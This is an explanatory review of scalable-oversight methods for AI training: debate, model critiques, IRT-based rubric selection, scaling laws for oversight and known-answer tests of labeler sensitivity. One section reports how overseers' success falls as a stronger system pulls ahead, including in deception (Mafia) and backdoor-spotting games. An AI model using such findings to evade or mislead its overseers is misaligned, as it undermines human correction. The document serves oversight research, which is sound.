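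Earlier work by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more encouraging, since people who consulted a model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to be right. They suggest that people succeeded more simply, by answering what they knew and otherwise deferring to the model. A person who knows 30% of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 70% of the time will score 79%, even if they can't evaluate any of its arguments. If the model is right 98% of the time, the same person adds only 0.6 percentage points to its accuracy.

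Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments similarly found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Labelers asked to correct a better model are in the same position.

Debate has produced larger gains, mostly when the judge lacks a document that the debaters have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. They answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, and 88% after reading a debate between two models that could see the story and quote from it. When a single model argued for an answer assigned to it, judges became less accurate as the model got stronger. Having two models argue opposite sides seems to prevent this, at least when a quotation can settle the dispute.

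Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat direct answering when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when judge and debaters had the same text and differed only in skill. Most of the hidden differences that worry developers come from a gap in skill, as when a labeler reads every line of a long proof and still misses the flaw.

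Critiques take less work for the labeler than a full debate. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Summaries can be checked against the original text, so this result has the same limitation as the debates about stories.

### Asking smaller questions

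Another approach is to break one difficult judgement into several easy ones. A labeler who cannot compare two medical answers may be able to say whether each one mentions a dangerous drug interaction. Developers often write a list of such criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt and have a model judge the response on every criterion.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each response as an examinee and each criterion as a question. A small network reads the criterion and predicts its difficulty b and discrimination a. With θ for the quality of the response and u = a(θ − b), the criterion's Fisher information is

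a²φ(u)² / (P(1 − P)),

where φ is the height of the normal curve at u and P is the area to its left, which is the chance of meeting the criterion. This is the two-parameter model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one, and the best criterion is again one that the response has a 50% chance of meeting. At 98%, only about a fifth of the information is left.

The system works on eight responses to a prompt at once. It picks the criterion that gives the most total information about the eight, has GPT-5.5 judge each response on it, updates its estimates of the responses' quality, and picks again. Training with half the usual number of judgements scored within 0.1 points of ordinary training with the full rubric, averaged over four datasets of mostly medical and scientific questions.

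That comparison makes the result look slightly better than it is. With the full rubric, Yazdani and colleagues' scoring method beat ordinary training by 1.7 points on their main model, so halving the judgements seems to remove nearly all of that advantage. Each result also comes from a single training run. Most of the benefit in predicting judgements came from difficulty, since setting every discrimination to 1 lowered the average accuracy measure only from 79.5% to 79.4%.

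Nobody has yet shown that the method works with human labelers, but the saving should be worth more with them because their time costs more. A bigger limitation is that the labeler answers only the questions in the rubric. If the rubric omits the decisive flaw, both responses can meet every criterion, and selecting criteria more carefully will not reveal the flaw.

### How oversight weakens as the capability gap grows

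All of these methods should work less well as the model pulls further ahead of its judge. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, model this as a game between an overseer and a stronger system. Each side has an Elo score for the game, as chess players do, and the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(G/400)),

where G is the stronger side's lead in the game. This is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale, with the gap now between the two players instead of two responses. A lead of 400 points leaves the overseer with a 9% chance.

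One model treats oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, where a lead in general ability need not produce an equal lead in the game. A player's score is flat while it is too weak to play, rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once it has mastered the game. In a good oversight method, the overseer's score rises quickly with general ability and the other player's rises slowly.

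They fitted these curves to language models playing four games, then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points if each supervised model in turn supervised a stronger one. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The exact figures are specific to these games and to overseers that were themselves models, so they are weak evidence about a particular team of labelers. But the large differences between games suggest that the choice of method matters as much as the size of the gap.

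### Measuring sensitivity with known answers

To test whether these methods help their labelers, developers need pairs where they already know which response is better. They can plant an error in a good answer, use computer-checked proofs, or have experts spend days judging a small set. They mix these pairs, unmarked, with the ordinary ones and show each in both orders so that a preference for the left or right side cancels out.

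Suppose labelers pick the better response in 60% of these pairs when they work alone and in 75% when they also read a critique. If the pairs have similar gaps, the log-odds of a correct choice are βΔ, which is 0.41 without the critique and 1.10 with it. The developer may not know Δ, but it is the same in both conditions, so the critique has raised β by a factor of 2.7. On close pairs, where information is proportional to β², one assisted label provides about as much information as 7.3 unassisted ones. The critique is therefore worth using unless each assisted judgement costs more than about seven times as much as an unassisted one. With 200 judgements in each condition, the standard error of the 15-point difference is under five points.

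If the critiques are right 75% of the time, labelers who always obey them will also score 75%, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether labelers are judging the responses themselves. To detect obedience, the developer should include critiques that favor the worse response and measure how often labelers reject them. If labelers follow good and bad critiques equally often, the critiques have biased them towards the critic (the term η in Xing's formula) without making them more sensitive to which response is better.

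Developers can also use pairs with known answers to decide who should judge what. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, the most sensitive person's β was six times the least sensitive person's, so on an even match, one label from the most sensitive person gave as much information as 36 from the least sensitive. A developer can use known pairs to estimate each person's sensitivity separately for code, law and fiction. This takes more known pairs but avoids assuming that a good judge of one subject is a good judge of the others.

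Response times could add a little to this, and labeling platforms usually record them already. In the bar experiment, a developer would need at least 29 response times to get one bit of information about the size of the gap. Labelers also spend most of their time on two long answers reading them, and that reading time would have to be subtracted first. Eye movements were more closely related to the choice itself. An extra second looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference. But people may look longer at an option because they have already started to prefer it.

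In a known-answer test, a planted error such as a wrong date is probably easier to spot than a mistake that a strong model made and did not correct. If so, the test overestimates labelers' sensitivity to natural errors, and the developer will trust their labels on those errors too much.

### Spending expensive judgement where it helps

A developer who has estimates of β can use them directly in the selection rule. For example, the responses in pair B of the five-pair pool differ by 2.4 on the first feature, which labelers see clearly. Those in pair C differ by 2 on the second feature, for which β is 0.1 without help and 0.5 with a critique. Suppose an ordinary judgement takes two minutes and an assisted one takes ten.

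| Judgement | β | Minutes | D-optimal gain | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, ordinary | 1 | 2 | 0.439 | 0.220 |
| C, ordinary | 0.1 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| C, with a critique | 0.5 | 10 | 0.250 | 0.025 |

A rule that assumed β = 1 everywhere would send C to an unassisted labeler first. With the measured values, the rule starts with B. Each label on B lowers the gain from the next, and after 18 labels an assisted judgement of C becomes the better use of time. An unassisted judgement of C is never the better use of time, because judging C with the critique gives 25 times as much information and takes only five times as long.

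Selection can direct specialists, critiques, debates and extra time in this way, because each raises β at a known cost. It can also choose which model versions to pair, although ordering such pairs may require no labels. But selection cannot raise β itself. Xing likewise argues that active selection in general is no substitute for attention it leaves unchanged. If the best available critique leaves β at zero for some feature, the rule will allocate the whole budget to other things.

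Applying the rule also requires knowing that C involves a feature labelers miss, and the pairs where labelers most need help may look ordinary. A developer can reduce the risk of missing these pairs by giving the full treatment to a random sample, whatever the reward model predicts. If 2% of pairs have a hidden difference that careful judgement would reveal, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing at least one. If several come from the same kind of task, the developer can make known-answer pairs for that task and measure β there.
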